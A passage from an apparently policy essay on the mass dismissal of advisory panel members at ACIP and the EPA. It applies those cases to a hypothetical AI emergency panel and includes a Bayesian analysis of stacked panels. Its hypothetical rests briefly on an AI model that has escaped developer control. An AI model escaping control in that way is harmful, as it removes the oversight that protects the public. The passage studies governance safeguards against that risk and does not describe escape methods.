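Kennedy also argued that ACIP's members had too many financial ties to vaccine makers. At his confirmation hearing, he said 97 percent of them had conflicts of interest. *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees* (Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie, 2025) examined the conflicts that members reported at 99 voting meetings from 2000 to 2024.

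The share of members with a reported conflict fell from 42.8 percent to 5.0 percent over those years. From 2016 on it averaged 6.2 percent, or less than one person per meeting. Most of these conflicts involved research funding, and fewer than 1 percent of members reported personal income such as consulting fees or stock. ACIP expects members to stay out of discussions and votes on any product for which they have a current conflict.

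Accounts differ on where Kennedy got his 97 percent figure. Kanter and colleagues trace it to a 2000 congressional report about a single vaccine, while Think Global Health traces it to a 2009 audit that found omissions in disclosure forms from all of the CDC's advisory bodies. In either case, the figure doesn't describe the people he dismissed.

Some evidence supports Kennedy. The Washington Examiner looked up the dismissed members in a federal database and found that drug companies had paid them more than $200,000 in total from 2017 to 2023. Seven had received over $1,000 each in consulting fees from vaccine makers, and two had received more than $50,000 each from drug companies.

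These payments are compatible with the low conflict rates. The study counted ties that members reported for the meetings they attended, and many of the payments probably came before the recipients joined the committee, since most recipients joined in 2024. An old consulting fee might still make someone friendlier to a manufacturer. The study also couldn't detect unreported ties, but it may have overstated the problem in other cases by counting past relationships.

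The CDC's website listed a conflict for only one of the 17, a Stanford professor who had worked on safety monitoring for Pfizer. She did not vote on four kinds of vaccine, which is how conflict-of-interest rules are supposed to work. At worst, the payments justified a close look at about seven members. They don't explain why Kennedy dismissed the rest, or why he began naming replacements two days later without the usual screening.

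Conflicts of interest would be a harder problem for an AI panel, because so many qualified people have ties to AI companies that a secretary could nearly always find a payment to object to. A statute should therefore specify in advance which ties disqualify a member and which only require the member to sit out a vote.

#### Regan's case for undoing an earlier stacking

Regan's reasons were easier to check, because the Government Accountability Office (GAO) had already audited the EPA's appointments from October 2016 to March 2018. EPA staff normally write down which candidates they consider best qualified, and why, before the administrator chooses. According to GAO's *EPA Advisory Committees* (2019), the agency skipped this step for 20 people it appointed to the Science Advisory Board and CASAC in fiscal year 2018. Managers instead asked for briefings and chose from the full list of nominees.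 For the EPA's other committees, staff had written down their recommendations.

GAO also reviewed 74 financial disclosure forms from eight EPA committees and found that no ethics official had certified 17 of them. Federal ethics reviewers had found similar lapses in documents from 2015, before Pruitt became administrator. But the Science Advisory Board's academic share fell unusually far, from 77 to 50 percent in about 15 months by GAO's count. It fell only from 83 to 82 percent over the same period after President Obama took office.

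The EPA replied that the briefings had given managers a better understanding of the candidates. It said it had deliberately reduced the number of academics because 77 percent was too much for one group. This is a legitimate view of balance. But the agency did not give GAO the briefing documents, so GAO could not check how it had compared the candidates. GAO did not find that any of the 20 was unqualified.

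The audit supported a complaint about how the EPA had chosen some members, but Regan dismissed all 49. Three-year terms that began during the audited part of fiscal year 2018 would have ended by March 2021, when he acted, so many of the people he dismissed had probably joined or started new terms after the period that GAO studied. In a related objection, Graham pointed out that the board's newest members had been appointed in 2020 under rules that complied with the court rulings on grant holders. He wanted Regan to review each member's performance.

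Other former board members also objected. Robert Mace, a dismissed member who had served under both Obama and Trump, said the message seemed to be "each administration gets its own science" (Bogardus, 2021, *Regan’s contentious bid to reset EPA scientific integrity*). Michael Honeycutt, who chaired the board until 2020, thought that Pruitt and Wheeler were wrong to exclude grant holders and that Regan was wrong to fire the board. Regan answered that he had consulted career staff and that the decision "was not politically motivated at all."

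His case looks better for CASAC than for the larger Science Advisory Board. Wheeler had abolished the expert panel that CASAC relied on, while the board had criticized the administration that appointed it. Even CASAC was less uniform than its critics implied. Its members "did not reach consensus" on the annual soot limit before the 2020 decision, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026).

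### The price of full protection

A ban on dismissing members of these panels would have stopped Kennedy from restaffing ACIP, but it would also have forced Regan to keep the committee that Pruitt and Wheeler left behind. Cox could have finished his second term on CASAC in the fall of 2023, well after the EPA finished updating its evidence on soot in May 2022.

Protecting a panel after it has been restaffed can also keep the new appointees in place. CDC's *ACIP Membership Roster* shows that a member Kennedy appointed in June 2025 has a term ending on June 30, 2029, five months after the next president takes office. If Congress had responded to that summer's dismissals by protecting ACIP's members, it would have protected Kennedy's appointees from the next health secretary. Anyone who proposes such a rule should first consider who will be on the panel when it takes effect.

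One compromise would let a secretary remove a member if an outside auditor found that the appointment was made without steps required by law. Regan could then have removed any of the 20 whose paperwork was missing and kept the others. But audits are slow. GAO published its July 2019 report 16 months after the end of the period it studied.

Congress could also let a secretary replace everyone but delay the dismissals, perhaps for 90 days and until the panel has dealt with any pending report. A new administration could then have its own experts within months, but couldn't install them in the middle of an emergency. Either compromise might fail in court under *Slaughter* if the panel has binding powers.

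### Seven tests of a replacement

Outsiders usually can't see an official's motives, but they can answer most of these questions from public records:

| Test | ACIP 2025 | EPA 2021 | EPA 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the official give specific reasons that hold up? | Conflicts of interest, with little support in recent records | Three named faults, partly backed by auditors and a court | "Politicization," with no examples |
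| Did the official judge members individually? | No, dismissed all 17 | No, dismissed all 49 | No, dismissed everyone |
| Were nominations open? | No public call | Yes, almost immediately, and dismissed members could reapply | Yes, but three months later |
| Do the new members have relevant expertise? | A judge found meaningful vaccine experience in 6 of 15 | Four of CASAC's seven members had served on it before | Many academics on the larger board, none on CASAC |
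| Was a known decision coming up? | Yes, a meeting 16 days later | Yes, a review of the soot limit | Yes, three air pollution reviews |
| Do the new members' known views lean one way? | Mixed, but several had criticized vaccines or COVID-19 policy | Disputed in court | CASAC's chair had led the committee when it backed the old soot limit |
| Is there room for dissent? | Split votes on record, but medical societies lost their role | Minority view on soot on record | Too early to tell |

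ACIP in 2025 does worst overall and the EPA in 2021 does best. Winter reported that Regan's new CASAC had two members he had just dismissed, two who returned from earlier service and three newcomers, a mix that a simple purge would not produce. But Regan did no better than the others on individual review or timing. Biden had ordered a review of the soot decision before the dismissals. In June 2021, the EPA announced that it would reconsider the limit, and Regan named the new committee the same month. An official who wanted support for a decision he already had in mind might well have done the same.

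The timing of a replacement is weak evidence of an improper motive at the EPA, because the agency's advisers almost always have some review underway. It would be much stronger evidence in the case of an AI panel that seldom votes. If a company reported an escaped model on Sunday and the secretary replaced the panel on Tuesday, it would be hard to think of an innocent explanation.

The test of known views is the easiest to misuse. Voices for Vaccines, a group that promotes vaccination, said the backgrounds of Kennedy's first appointees ranged from clinical pediatrics to anti-vaccine advocacy. Some generally supported routine childhood vaccines. Medical Economics' *ACIP* (2025) reports that when members introduced themselves that September, they said they had studied, recommended and received vaccines. But critics cited by AJMC (2026) noted that one of Kennedy's appointees had claimed without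 evidence that COVID-19 vaccines cause miscarriages.

Regan faced a similar accusation from the opposing side. Cox and Stanley Young, a dismissed member of the Science Advisory Board, sued the EPA, arguing that it had passed over candidates who doubted the case for tighter limits. A trial judge ruled in 2022 that the new CASAC was lawful. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2024 because the two scientists lacked standing, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Young v. EPA*, so the committee's legality remains unsettled.

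The appeals court did comment on the evidence. *DC Circuit rebuffs claims from EPA advisers Biden fired* (King, 2024) quotes Judge Justin Walker's view that the committee's position on "one isolated standard does not demonstrate bias in the selection process," since it advises on many others. This reasoning wouldn't apply to an AI panel that existed to answer one question. If all the new members had already taken the secretary's side on that question, the panel would have no other work to weigh against it.

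Nearly every qualified person will have an opinion about AI risk, so a published opinion shouldn't disqualify anyone. A more useful test is whether the new members, as a group, lean the way the official wants.

These tests should not be scored by simply adding up the passes, because a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. A careful official can pass most of them and still choose members for their opinions, so passing is only modest evidence of good faith. Failing suggests a problem, because an honest official could easily publish reasons and ask for nominations.

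### How much the new panel's finding is worth

Doubts about a panel also affect how much people can learn from its finding. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how large this effect can be. The numbers here are illustrative because nobody has measured how often such panels make mistakes.

Let *p* be the chance of a real emergency before the panel votes, *t* the share of real emergencies that the panel certifies, and *f* the share of false ones that it certifies. After the panel certifies an emergency, the chance that it is real is:

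*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 reports of possible AI emergencies are real, so that *p* is 10 percent. An independent panel that certifies 80 percent of real emergencies and 10 percent of false ones would certify 80 real and 90 false. Its certifications would be right in 80 of 170 cases, or 47 percent, which is nearly five times the chance before the vote.

If an official stacked the panel to certify, it might approve 95 percent of real emergencies and 85 percent of false ones. Out of 100 real emergencies and 900 false ones, it would certify 95 real and 765 false, so its certifications would be right only 11 percent of the time. The public would learn almost nothing from the panel's vote, because 10 percent of the claimed emergencies were real to begin with.

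| Panel | Real emergencies certified | False ones certified | Chance of an emergency if it certifies | Chance if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80% | 10% | 47% | 2% |
| Stacked to certify | 95% | 85% | 11% | 4% |
| Even chance of independent or stacked to certify | 87.5% | 47.5% | 17% | 3% |
| Stacked to deny | 30% | 1% | 77% | 7% |
| Even chance of independent or stacked to deny | 55% | 5.5% | 53% | 5% |

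If people think there is an even chance that the panel is stacked to certify, its certification raises the probability of an emergency to only 17 percent. This is well below 29 percent, the midpoint between 47 percent for a panel known to be independent and 11 percent for one known to be stacked. It is lower because a stacked panel certifies 86 percent of the time and an independent one only 17 percent, so certification also raises the chance that the panel is stacked from 50 to 83 percent.

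Even a small suspicion that the panel is stacked weakens its finding. If people see a 10 percent chance that the panel is stacked to certify, its finding raises their estimate of the probability of an emergency to 34 percent instead of 47.

If a panel stacked to deny emergencies certifies one anyway, its finding is more convincing than an independent panel's, because a stacked panel rarely certifies an emergency without good reason. Its certification raises the chance that the emergency is real to 77 percent. The Science Advisory Board's criticism of Trump's deregulation was similarly persuasive because his own administration had appointed many of the board's members.

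Such a panel will usually refuse, however, and its refusal does little to reassure anyone who knows how the official chose it. A refusal by an independent panel lowers the chance of an emergency from 10 percent to 2 percent, while a refusal by a panel stacked to deny lowers it only to 7 percent. People would still face most of the original risk, while the government could cite a formal finding that there was no emergency.

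The rows with an even chance assume only that people can't tell whether the panel was stacked. Suspicion alone can therefore destroy much of a finding's value, even when an official replaced the members for good reasons and chose the new ones fairly. Morrisey (2021), then West Virginia's attorney general, told Regan that such "wholesale restructuring" called the boards' future objectivity into question. After the latest EPA replacements, Foley Hoag said judges might give the boards' advice less weight.

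A company that faces a shutdown has a reason to spread this kind of suspicion even about a fair panel. An official who expects to need a believable finding should therefore publish the reasons for any dismissals, the list of nominees and the new members' qualifications before an emergency. If they come out afterward, people will reasonably wonder whether the official wrote the explanation to fit the vote.

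Other evidence can make up for some of the lost trust. If a verifier's report had already raised the chance of a real emergency to 50 percent, certification by the suspect panel in the third row would raise it to 65 percent, compared with 89 percent for an independent panel. A matching finding from an independent reserve panel would also help. Starting again from 10 percent, the suspect panel's certification would raise the chance to 17 percent, and the reserve's finding would then raise it to 62 percent. The 62 percent figure assumes the two panels' mistakes are unrelated. If both relied on the same faulty test results from the developer, the second finding would add much less.
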